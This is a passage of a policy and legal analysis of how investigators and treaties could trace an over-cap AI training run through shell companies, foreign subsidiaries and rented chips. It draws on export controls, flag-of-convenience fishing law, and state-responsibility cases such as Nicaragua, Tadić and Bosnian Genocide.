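A buyer who wants to stay hidden needs a company that can't be traced to him. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested how hard it is to get one for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that form companies for clients. They requested a confidential company and asked what documents they would have to supply. International standards already called for these firms to establish who their customers were.

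The researchers assigned versions of the email at random so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. Other versions cited the international rules, offered extra money for confidentiality, or gave the customer a profile that suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens and developing countries followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not affect compliance, but offering a premium reduced it markedly. The terrorist-financing profile deterred some firms, but not as many as it should have.

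The percentages are shares of replies, and many firms that never replied may have been refusing. The researchers also did not complete any purchases, so some firms might have asked for a passport before the sale went through. The researchers sent the emails more than a decade ago, before several countries tightened their rules, so compliance may well be better today.

However, a hidden buyer needs only one careless firm. If 22% of the firms that reply ask for nothing, and replies are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. If the rate is halved to 11%, the chance is still about 69%. The finding about tax havens also affects how an assessor should treat state B. A subsidiary's registration in a small offshore centre is weak evidence that the centre was lax, and company agents in the home state may be worse.

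### The disclosure rules at the end of 2026

The main international standard on company ownership is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The FATF tightened it in March 2022. Under it, companies should hold accurate and up-to-date information on their beneficial owners, and a public authority should hold it too, unless officials have another equally efficient way to get it. Countries should also ban new bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, and control the use of nominees, for example by making them disclose whom they act for. The FATF enforces the standard, which is not a treaty, through peer review and by publicly listing countries that do badly.

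Beneficial ownership records have two gaps. Countries may set the ownership threshold for a beneficial owner as high as 25%, so a company with five equal owners may have none above it. Anyone who controls the company by other means should still count, but somebody has to find that control. When a search for an owner fails, the usual fallback is to record a senior manager. The record for a state-owned company may therefore name a salaried executive, and a quick search would show a private individual rather than the state.

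The United States has moved the other way. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most US companies were to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury from January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but not owners who are US persons. Janford Realtor and Hao Global are both American companies, so neither would have to report under the narrowed rule, though prosecutors identified their owners anyway. The change hurts foreign investigators more, because they have no subpoena power and would have had to ask the US government for whatever the database contained.

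Export control had its own ownership test. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm that they owned 50% or more of, directly or indirectly. Their holdings were added together, so the rule covered a firm that two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of. A seller who knew that a buyer had a listed owner but couldn't establish the percentage had to resolve the question or apply for a licence. This was the best part of the rule, because unclear ownership could delay or block the buyer's purchase. The rule did not cover firms that listed companies controlled without owning at least half, and a listed company could evade it by holding shares through a nominee if nobody checked who the real owner was.

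The Commerce Department's rule extending export restrictions to companies majority-owned by a listed company applied for six weeks. After a trade truce with China, the department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. For a sale during that year, majority ownership by a listed company did not by itself trigger the restrictions. Anyone assessing a later sale should check whether the department has extended the suspension.

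A week after the year ended, Commerce announced that advanced-chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States, Ward reports. A headquarters is easier to verify than a chain of shareholders, and licensing lets officials ask about the user before the chips leave. But a company's location is a poor guide to whom it works for, since Janford Realtor, Hao Global and EarthMade all had American addresses.

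### From a buyer to a government

An investigator who traces the chips to a buyer must still connect that buyer to a government. The chip cases contain three kinds of evidence that might help, but all three are weak.

Money from China is the most common evidence of state involvement, but it is weak because private companies in China also pay by wire transfer. Links to the armed forces are somewhat better evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice says Megaspeed's customers included some "with ties to the Chinese military". A tie could be a supply contract, a shared research laboratory or a shareholding, and a company with any of these can still buy chips for its own reasons.

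The most direct claim of a sale to the state comes from the Lui case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". If that is right, the government was the customer and nobody would need to argue about private firms. But the charges are conspiracy to violate export-control laws, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and prosecutors can prove all of them without showing who the final customer was. In the same announcement, the lead prosecutor says only that the servers went to China. An assessor should treat the FBI official's remark as a lead to check, and remember that it comes from the government of China's main rival in AI.

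These prosecutions were not meant to settle state responsibility, so the absence of official orders from them is weak evidence that there were none. But the prosecutors had more investigative power than a treaty body is likely to get, and they mostly identified buyers, brokers and payers. Ownership evidence will usually identify a buyer but seldom show that a government directed the purchase. It can't clear a government either, because a state can direct a company in which it owns nothing, and some states run front companies of their own.

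### The subsidiary registered in B

In the example case, an investigator would begin in state C with the 4,000 chips. Their serial numbers lead to the manufacturer and then to the data-centre company that bought them. Kovar describes a transaction in which EarthMade allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, the 500 eight-chip servers needed to hold 4,000 chips would cost about $141 million, ten times the $14 million rent for the training run. The purchase is therefore the easiest transaction to find, and it leads to the company that rented out the chips. If that company filed an honest end-user statement when it bought them, nothing in the purchase trail is false.

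The lease names the subsidiary as tenant. It probably also includes a signature, a billing address and a technical contact. The contact may be the most useful of these, because a local director who signs papers for a fee will not know how to restart a failed training job. Access logs show which accounts ran the job and from where. If engineers at the parent firm in A logged in every day for ten weeks, those logins are better evidence of who used the chips than anything in B's register.

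The investigator next checks State B's records. If B follows Recommendation 24, its authorities can name the subsidiary's beneficial owner and, if a nominee holds the shares, whom the nominee represents. B may name the parent firm and its controlling shareholder, which settles who owns the subsidiary. It may name only a senior manager, because no shareholder of the parent passes the ownership threshold. Or it may have only an unverified name that doesn't help identify the owner, in which case the investigator has to seek the information from the bank. Owning a foreign subsidiary and renting computing capacity through it are both ordinary and lawful, so even identifying the controlling shareholder doesn't show wrongdoing without evidence of the undeclared training run.

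The rent came from the subsidiary's account, which was funded by the loan from A's state-owned bank. That loan is the first link to the government of A. The bank owns no shares in the subsidiary or the parent, so even a complete ownership chart would not show the government.

The investigator now needs the loan file to learn the loan's stated purpose, its interest rate, whether anyone guaranteed it, and who approved it. If the stated purpose is "general working capital" and a branch manager signed the loan, the link to the government is weak. A ministry's guarantee, or a purpose clause that mentions the model, would give the investigator a reason to ask what officials wanted and what they knew. The file is in state A, whose government owns the bank and has the most to lose from handing it over.

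## Which state answers when a firm trains abroad

In the example case, an ownership search may lead to a parent firm in state A, a subsidiary registered in state B and a cluster in state C. This would identify who did the training, but not which government should have stopped it. A state can have a duty to stop a firm only if it has some authority over that firm, and A, B and C each have a different kind of authority.

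### Territory, nationality and control

State C has the strongest authority because the data centre is on its territory. It can inspect the data centre, fine the company that runs it or cut off its power, and no other state may do so without C's consent. A state can pass laws that apply to its nationals abroad, but its officials can't enforce them on foreign soil. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship.

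A may also be answerable on territorial grounds. Even if the chips were abroad, the engineers who ran the job may have logged in to the cluster every day from the parent's offices in A. In that case, part of the conduct took place in A, where A's regulator could have visited them.

A company normally has the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed, whoever owns the shares. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice rejected a claim that Belgium brought for Belgian shareholders in a company formed in Canada. The case was about which state may protect a company rather than which state must police it. By the same test, though, a subsidiary formed in state B is a national of B, even if its parent is a national of state A.

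Some treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, also cover activities under a state's control. On a broad reading, A controls the subsidiary's work because A's law governs the parent, which can give the subsidiary orders. On a narrow reading, "control" refers to places that a state holds in fact, for example by military occupation, and the word adds nothing to A's obligations here. The broad reading requires only that A had the power to stop the firm. That is much easier to show than that A's officials were directing the firm, which would make its conduct A's own.

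### Ships and their flags

The closest precedent is fishing under flags of convenience, where a ship's owner registers it in a state he has little connection to. The ship takes that state's nationality, and the state has almost exclusive authority over it on the high seas. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but doesn't define the term. A 1986 UN convention would have set conditions for registration, but too few states joined for it to enter into force.

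In the *M/V Saiga* case in 1999, the law-of-the-sea tribunal, ITLOS, held that the "genuine link" requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states can't use it to challenge a ship's registration. If a court treated companies the same way, the fact that nobody works at the subsidiary in B would not allow other governments to ignore its registration there, or allow B to disown it.

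Owners register ships under these flags to cut regulatory costs, and many also build complicated corporate structures to limit their liability and hide who profits (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026, *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*). Changing a ship's name and flag also helps an owner disappear after an offence. A regional fisheries body can bind only its members, so fishing in its area under a non-member's flag may count as "unregulated" rather than illegal. A firm could get much the same benefit by training in a state that has not joined an AI treaty.

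Ship registries sell flags to earn fees and taxes on ships that may never visit the flag state. Even the paperwork can be done elsewhere, as a US company runs Liberia's registry from Virginia. A registry that punishes shipowners may lose them to a competitor, and it rarely suffers from what they do in other countries' waters.

*Threats of Longline Fishing to Global Albatross Diversity* uses flags of convenience as a proxy for illegal fishing because vessels flying them are much more likely to fish illegally, but it cautions that such vessels are not necessarily breaking the law. An assessor should likewise treat an offshore subsidiary as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of wrongdoing.

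The best data on reflagging come from Jaeyoon Park and colleagues' *Tracking Elusive and Shifting Identities of the Global Fishing Fleet* (2023), which combines ten years of satellite tracking for 35,000 fishing and support vessels with records from more than 40 public registries to follow vessels through changes of name and flag. *Research Helps Unmask Shifting Vessel Identities in the Global Fishing Fleet*, a summary by Global Fishing Watch, which led the work, reports that 116 states were involved in reflagging but that 20 of them accounted for about 80% of cases. Vessels that were internationally unregulated or not publicly authorised did close to a fifth of the fishing on the high seas.

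Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding* describes weaknesses in the tracking signal. A crew can switch it off or transmit a false name, and few vessels under 24 metres carry a transmitter. The figures also include lawful changes of flag. Still, the concentration is encouraging for designers of an AI treaty, because if offshore training clustered in the same way, pressure on a couple of dozen governments would reach most of it.

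### The 2015 opinion on illegal fishing

Stephens (2015) explains in *ITLOS Advisory Opinion* that seven West African states, whose fisheries were mostly exploited to the limit or beyond, asked the tribunal what obligations flag states have when their vessels fish illegally in another country's exclusive economic zone. The coastal state controls fishing in this zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

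ITLOS (2015) placed the primary responsibility for preventing illegal fishing on the coastal state, but said other states keep their own obligations. A flag state must take the necessary measures to ensure that its nationals and the vessels flying its flag do not fish illegally. As in deep-seabed mining, this is a duty of conduct, so the flag state is liable only if it failed to take all necessary and appropriate measures. The tribunal also considered it irrelevant whether the illegal fishing was isolated or repeated, so a government can't excuse its own negligence on the ground that the illegal fishing happened only once.

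Under the opinion, those measures include ensuring that the flag state's vessels are properly marked and having ways to monitor compliance. Sanctions must be heavy enough to deter violations and to deprive offenders of what they gained. If another state reports a suspected violation, the flag state must investigate, remedy the situation where appropriate and tell the reporting state what it did. In AI training, the gain is mainly the trained model, so a fine that let the firm keep the model would not meet the standard for sanctions.

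In the example, C resembles the coastal state and B the flag state. The duty concerning nationals could make A responsible, since the parent is A's national and may have run the training itself. That argument is weaker if the parent only held shares and the subsidiary's own staff did the work.

Advisory opinions do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, although governments and later courts take them seriously. More importantly, the tribunal derived these duties from particular articles of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, so it could apply them to flag states that had not joined the West African fisheries convention. No general treaty on AI training exists for a court to rely on in the same way.

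### Ports and markets

When flag states did little, other governments turned to the places where fish are landed and sold. An international agreement on port inspections, which has 84 parties according to Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, requires members to bar foreign vessels implicated in illegal fishing from using their ports. Suspected vessels are now more likely to enter a strict port after meeting a cargo ship at sea, which suggests they have already handed over their suspect catch. High-risk cargo ships under flags of convenience tend to visit ports with little capacity for monitoring.

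So some of the trade moved instead of stopping, but moving has drawbacks. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* followed 72 vessels through 147 suspected illegal activities between 1995 and 2009, many of them involving toothfish, a valuable Southern Ocean fish. In the first five years, Argentina and Chile, both members of the regional conservation body, accounted for 40% of the known flags, and Belize and Panama, which were not members, accounted for another 34%. As enforcement tightened, operators shifted towards flag states with weaker governance, yet estimated illegal fishing fell substantially. Enforcement can therefore be worthwhile even if determined offenders evade it.

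The European Union put pressure on the states themselves. Under a regulation in force since 2010, it can warn a country that tolerates illegal fishing (a "yellow card") and then ban imports of fish caught by its vessels (a "red card"). It imposed a ban on Belize in March 2014 and lifted it that December, after Belize reformed its rules. There is stronger evidence that these warnings changed laws than that they changed catches. Still, they seem to have had more effect than fines on owners. Le Billon and colleagues cite a 2006 calculation that, even if authorities caught 20% of offenders, fines would have had to rise 24-fold to make illegal fishing unprofitable.

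### Chinese firms in Southeast Asia

AI companies already work through subsidiaries abroad, and much of this activity has been lawful, or at least arguably so. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but US export controls did not cover AI services to their subsidiaries. These sales involved the use of finished models, not training, so they are stronger evidence about corporate structure than about compute.

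The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres with Nvidia chips. Earlier that year, the *Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, or about 2,400 chips at eight per server. It signed for the servers first through a Singapore subsidiary and later through a company registered in Malaysia. Apart from the treaty, this arrangement is nearly the same as the example case.

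Until late 2026, American rules treated buying chips and renting them differently. A Chinese-owned company needed a licence to buy advanced chips wherever it was. Quartz (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department confirmed this requirement in May and said it had been in place since 2023. But a company that was neither Chinese nor Chinese-owned could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer.

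The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the licence requirement for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It also requires a licence if an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the rule now covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

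Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The example cluster is more than five times that size. But even 758 H100s at 40% utilisation would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days, so a threshold that makes sense for export control is too loose for a treaty like the one in the example.

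Other features of the US rule would transfer well. It covers a data centre that takes on a restricted customer after the chips have arrived, and it adds together sites that are networked to work as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, is more worrying, because a dishonest tenant could claim to be training a recommender system.

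The legality of the earlier rentals remains disputed. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on these controls, says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about past data-centre deployments. An assessor examining a 2025 run therefore shouldn't assume that American law either permitted or forbade it. The run's status under American law also wouldn't settle whether it breached a treaty, because a US licence can't authorise training that a treaty prohibits.

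China has also shown that a home state may claim authority over a firm that has moved abroad. Manus, a developer of AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. The case didn't involve a training run, since Manus built its product largely on other companies' models. But a government that claims authority over a relocated firm to keep its technology will struggle to argue that it has no authority over a similar relocated firm that breaks a treaty.

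### How far the comparison holds

A cluster needs a building, a large power supply and hardware that comes from only a few suppliers, so it is harder to move than a ship. A state always has full authority over the site of a data centre on land. This makes C's position more demanding than that of a coastal state, which has to patrol a huge area of water for boats that may soon leave.

A training job is far easier to move than a ship. Developers regularly save a model's state so that they can resume training after a failure, and they can resume it in another country. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would suit a model of roughly 300 billion parameters, whose saved state might take up 4 terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection could transfer that in about an hour, provided the firm had already copied the training data. If the firm trained the model in eleven countries in turn, it would use about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in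 each, just under the cap, and each part would take less than a week on a cluster like the one in the example.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with this trick fairly well, because its cap applies to the whole training run rather than to each site. If the firm claimed that each part was a separate run, every part after the first would probably count as post-training (further training of an existing model), which has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Each host would also have to report its part in advance, because each part exceeds 10²² FLOP. In practice, though, somebody would have to notice that eleven reports, or eleven missing reports, concern the same model.

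Host states seem to have an incentive similar to that of ship registries in fishing, and perhaps a stronger one, not to ask a large foreign customer many questions. A registry earns modest fees, whereas a host state gains construction work, electricity sales and tax revenue from a data centre that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But a host state is also easier to put pressure on. A shipowner can abandon a blacklisted flag within weeks, while a data centre can't leave a blacklisted country, and its chips will need replacing within a few years.

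The United States is already using host states' dependence on its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of its new rule with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, among other measures. These threats resemble the EU's warnings to countries over illegal fishing, except that here the seller applies the pressure. They work only while the United States dominates the chip market, and a host state could turn to Chinese chips instead. They also serve one government's interests, so a host state that loses its licences has not necessarily broken any international obligation.

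B is almost exactly like a flag state. It supplies a nationality, collects a fee and may never see the business. The main difference is that an AI firm needs B less than a ship needs a flag. A ship without a flag is in serious legal trouble, but a parent firm that rented the chips in its own name would lose only some concealment.

### Dividing the duty among A, B and C

In their notes, Scher and colleagues apply Article VIII(4) of the draft treaty to an example in which a firm, a worker and chips are in three different countries. The article forbids parties to assist or encourage prohibited research, and lists ways of doing so. The listed activities would apply to the example as follows.

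| State | Ground for a duty | Part in the run | Closest terms in Article VIII(4) | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | Nationality of the parent; territory, if the engineers worked there | The parent's direction and the state bank's loan | "supervising", "funding" | Require firms to report training abroad; order the parent to stop |
| B (registration) | Nationality of the subsidiary | The subsidiary's lease | "procuring" | Verify the owner; answer inquiries; sanction the subsidiary |
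| C (host) | Territory | Building, power and chips | "hosting", "providing controlled tools or chips" | Declare the cluster; check large tenants; shut down the run |

On this division, C has the first duty because only C can enter the building. But A probably has the most influence, since it can reach the people who decided to train the model and threaten to prosecute them. The albatross study recommends that countries publish registers of their whole fishing fleets, including foreign-flagged vessels that their nationals own. A could likewise require its firms to list every large cluster they use abroad, under any company name. B has a small duty, since it would be unreasonable to expect a company registry to detect a training run.

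The drafters' notes support this division better than the wording of Article VIII(4) does. That provision covers what "Parties" do, and the parties are states. A's loan is covered only if the bank's act counts as A's own, and C can answer that a private company did the hosting. Article VIII(3) does require each state to prevent prohibited research by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but a company that rents out chips is not doing research. Under the notes, each state must prohibit and prevent the individual activities, which is the better policy. A tribunal could use the notes to resolve an ambiguity, but it might decide that the text isn't ambiguous.

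Article VIII(4) also applies only to research that the treaty's technical body has classified as prohibited. The categories open to restriction include better methods for training general-purpose systems, and methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". A firm that split its run among eleven hosts with a technique designed for that purpose might fall into the second category. A firm that used a well-known training method on 4,000 chips would probably fall into neither, even though its run is ten times the cap. Whether the lender and the landlord are covered would then depend on the training method rather than the size of the run, which makes little sense for a treaty built around a compute cap.

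An assessor should therefore start with Article IV, which covers training by any entity within a party's jurisdiction. C has jurisdiction over the site, B over the subsidiary, and A over the parent. If the parent's engineers operated the cluster, it is reasonable to say the parent conducted the run, whatever name was on the lease. If the subsidiary had its own technical staff in C and received only money from A, the case against A under Article IV would be much weaker.

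### If C has not joined

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so if C stayed out, it would have no treaty duty to declare the cluster, report the run or admit inspectors. The general duty to prevent serious cross-border harm might still apply to C, but an accuser would have to show that this particular model posed a risk of such harm, and the number of operations used to train it would not be enough on its own.

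No one could bring the easiest claim either, which is that the cluster was not declared. Parties must declare the large clusters within their own jurisdiction, and a building in C is outside the jurisdiction of A and B. The draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries but does not oblige them to. Its Executive Council may ask a non-party for information, but the rule that a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours would not bind C.

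The draft relies mainly on restricting the supply of chips. Sales of AI chips to non-parties face a presumption of denial, so C's data centre should have trouble buying new ones. If a manufacturer in a fourth state sold it 4,000 H100s without authorisation after the treaty took effect, that state would itself be in breach. Chips that C's companies bought beforehand would remain in place, and there might be enough of them for several training runs.

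The draft treats renting less carefully. Its notes discuss whether to stop customers in non-party states from renting chips in party states, where inspectors would at least be watching. It is more dangerous for a party's firm to rent chips in a non-party state, but the articles on training and chips do not expressly ban this. The general duty in Article IV has to cover it, and A will argue that training in C by a company from B is outside A's jurisdiction.

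Article XII allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort against both parties and non-parties, up to sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Parties agree in advance not to treat such measured action as aggression. C has not agreed to this and keeps its rights under the UN Charter, including its protection against the use of force. Whether a training run could ever justify self-defence is highly contested, and a run as modest as the example would be a weak case for it.

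Because C is outside the treaty, A bears most of the duty to prevent the run. A can't send inspectors to the data centre, but it can question the parent's managers, order engineers on its own territory to log off and tell its bank to stop paying out the loan. If another government sent A the cluster's location and the parent's name in the third week, and A took none of these steps in the remaining seven weeks, C's absence from the treaty would be a poor excuse.

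## When a firm's act counts as the state's act

State A may be at fault for failing to stop the training run. The accusation that A did the training is more serious and harder to prove, because the run must then count as A's own act.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the grounds for treating conduct as a state's act. Article 4 covers the organs of the state, and Article 5 covers bodies that exercise public powers given to them by law. Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and Article 11 covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own. An accuser needs to prove only one of these grounds. If none applies, the training run counts as private conduct, unless the treaty has a special rule.

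### Organs and public powers

An organ is any part of the state's machinery at any level, including a city government as well as the cabinet. Domestic law usually shows which bodies are organs, but a state can't escape responsibility by denying that a body is an organ if it acts as one in practice. An organ's act counts as the state's even when it is commercial. If A's finance ministry had signed the loan to the firm, the loan would be A's act even at a market rate of interest.

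Article 5 covers companies that do some of the government's work. The Commission's examples include private guards who run a prison and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A company's act counts as the state's only if the company was using public power in that particular case. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests someone, but not when it sells tickets or buys rolling stock. The law must also give the company public authority specifically, and permission to do something under general regulation is not enough. A licence to train AI models therefore doesn't make a firm's training an act of the state. If a law put a firm in charge of inspecting other companies' clusters, the inspections would count as the state's acts, but the firm's own training probably would not.

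Under Article 7, if an official of A's AI agency secretly approved the run against orders, the approval is still A's act, provided the official was acting in an official capacity. Spain defended this rule in 1898, arguing that outsiders could rarely prove whether an agent had acted on orders. The rule would not cover an official who merely owned shares in the firm and gave it private advice.

### Why owning a company is not enough

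State ownership is so common that a rule attributing firms' acts to the states that own shares in them would cover a great many companies. Baetens (2021) cites a UN count of about 1,500 state-owned enterprises operating across borders in 2019, with more than $2 trillion in foreign assets. State-owned enterprises' share of the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, rose from 9% in 2005 to 23% in 2014. Rajavuori's *Between States and Firms* describes how states have also bought into private firms through bailouts and sovereign wealth funds. If a shareholding were enough, a government could breach a treaty through a company whose managers it had never spoken to.

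International law by default treats a company as separate from its owner, even if the owner is a state. When a state-owned oil company seized property, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to treat the seizure as Iran's act because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the company to do it. In other cases, tribunals attributed a company's conduct to the state because they found that the state had used its ownership to achieve a particular result. The separation also does not apply if the company is merely a device for fraud or evasion, as with some of the front companies that states have used to hide weapons programmes.

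In the example case, attributing the bank's loan to A depends on whether A used its ownership of the bank to get the loan made. If a credit committee approved the loan as ordinary business, it is probably not A's act, and the training run, which is one step further removed from A, is even less likely to be.

### Nicaragua and Tadić

Most disputes about private firms will depend on Article 8. Any one of instructions, direction or control is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. Courts have disagreed about how much control is required, mostly in cases about armed groups.

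In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for their abuses in general. The court first asked whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily, and the United States controlled them so fully, that they were in effect acting on its behalf in everything. It found no clear evidence of that, despite "heavy subsidies and other support". It then asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place, and found that general control over a dependent force did not prove this.

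Thirteen years later the appeals chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this approach in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It saw no reason for international law always to set such a high threshold. For an organised armed group, the chamber thought "overall control" was enough. The state had to do more than fund and equip the group. It also had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, but it did not have to order each one. For individuals and loose groups, the chamber still required specific instructions.

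The two courts were answering different questions. The Tadić chamber was trying a man for war crimes and had to decide whether the conflict was international, because that determined which rules applied to him. The Commission noted this difference in its commentary and left the degree of control to be judged case by case.

### The Bosnian Genocide judgment

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Yugoslavia, and Serbia later took Yugoslavia's place in the case. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes the case as the first that one country brought against another under the Genocide Convention. The judgment is the best guide to how a court would treat a state that funded a group and then denied responsibility for what it did.

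The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide but doesn't expressly forbid them to commit it. In its own summary, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the ICJ reasoned that the duty to prevent implies this ban, since it would be paradoxical for a state to have to stop others from doing what it could do itself. An AI treaty that only required states to prevent training above the cap would very likely imply that states may not do such training themselves.

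Because the charge was exceptionally grave, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had taken place and that it was attributable to Serbia. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. An unlawful training run is a much less grave charge than genocide, so a court might well accept weaker evidence, but it would be unwise to rely on that when building a case.

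The ICJ (2007) also explained how it weighed evidence. It was cautious about material that a party had prepared for the case or that came from a single source, and it preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. It gave particular attention to admissions against a state's own interest. It found the war crimes tribunal's findings after a full trial highly persuasive, and gave "a certain weight" to agreed facts after a guilty plea. It generally gave no weight to charges in an indictment, which were only one party's allegations. By these standards, most of the public record on chip smuggling would count for little until the trials are over.

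The court lacked some of the best evidence. Serbia had supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the court declined Bosnia's request to demand the full text. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented strongly on this point. A's loan file could present the same difficulty.

On attribution, the court first considered whether some Bosnian Serb officers were organs of Yugoslavia, which had paid their salaries. It found that they were not, because they were working for the Bosnian Serb authorities. The court then considered whether those authorities had been completely dependent on Yugoslavia. They had needed its help badly but had also disagreed with it over strategy, which indicated some real independence.

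The remaining basis was Article 8. The court confirmed the effective control test and required proof of instructions or control for each operation in which the violations occurred. It accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for classifying a conflict, but said that using it to decide responsibility stretched the link between a state and the conduct "almost to breaking point". The court did not apply an easier test to genocide because of its seriousness. The evidence indicated that Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade, so the court found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide.

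Bosnia also argued that Serbia had been complicit. The court rejected this too, because nobody had proved that the authorities in Belgrade kept supplying aid while fully aware that it would be used for genocide.

The court still found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. This duty of conduct arose once the state knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk, and its extent depended on the state's influence. Serbia's government had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government, and in 1993 the court had ordered it to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Serbia could not show that it had tried to do so in July 1995. Dworkin (2007), in *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide*, wrote that the court "did not let Serbia off the hook completely". The court also found that Serbia had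 breached its duty to punish genocide by not handing over the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić for trial.

Bosnia nevertheless received no compensation. It did not have to show that Serbian efforts would have succeeded in order to establish the breach, but the court refused compensation because it was not sufficiently certain that those efforts would have averted the genocide. It held that its declaration of the breach was adequate satisfaction. The causal link may be easier to prove for a training run, because A and C each had a direct way to stop it. Putting a price on the damage would be harder than proving that link.

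### Which test suits an AI firm

There is a serious case for a looser test. Governments and firms control the evidence of a secret order, and a minister can give such an order in a conversation that leaves no record. Al-Khasawneh argued in the Bosnian case that requiring control over each operation would let states pursue criminal policies through surrogates without direct responsibility. The Tadić chamber's reasoning about organised groups also applies fairly well to companies, because whoever controls the top of a hierarchy doesn't need to instruct the people at the bottom.

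The main argument for the strict test is that a state should answer only for what it did. An AI treaty adds a practical reason, because a cap works only if each government supervises its firms closely, with powers to approve large runs, inspect clusters and shut them down. Under a loose enough test, an accuser could present those powers as control. The government that supervised its firms most closely would then be the easiest to blame for a run that one of them hid, which would give governments a reason to supervise less. The strict test avoids this, and a state that merely tolerated the run can still be responsible for failing to prevent it.

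The strict test is also easier to meet for AI training than it was in Nicaragua. The contras fought a long campaign in which a fighter could commit an atrocity that the United States had not ordered. A training run above the cap is itself the violation, so if a ministry ordered a run of that size, it ordered the unlawful act.

Subsidies alone don't make a firm's acts attributable to the state under either test, since even the Tadić chamber required more than "mere financing and equipping". For public contracts, attribution depends on what the state ordered. If a ministry buys finished AI services, it hasn't directed anyone to train a model. If it orders a model, the Commission would ask whether the unlawful part was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it, because a state that gives lawful instructions generally isn't responsible if the firm carries them out unlawfully. If no developer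 could meet the state's specification with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the breach would be part of the task. That would be hard to prove, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability.

The overall control and effective control tests could produce different answers when the Communist Party supervises a firm. Many large Chinese companies have Party committees. Suppose a committee regularly reviewed a firm's plans and approved its senior appointments but had never discussed the covert training run. An accuser could perhaps call that overall control, but it wouldn't be effective control. A court would also have to decide whether the committee was acting for the state. In a one-party state it may well have been, since a state's organs are identified by practice as well as by law. But a committee made up of the firm's own managers may be doing little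 more than company business.

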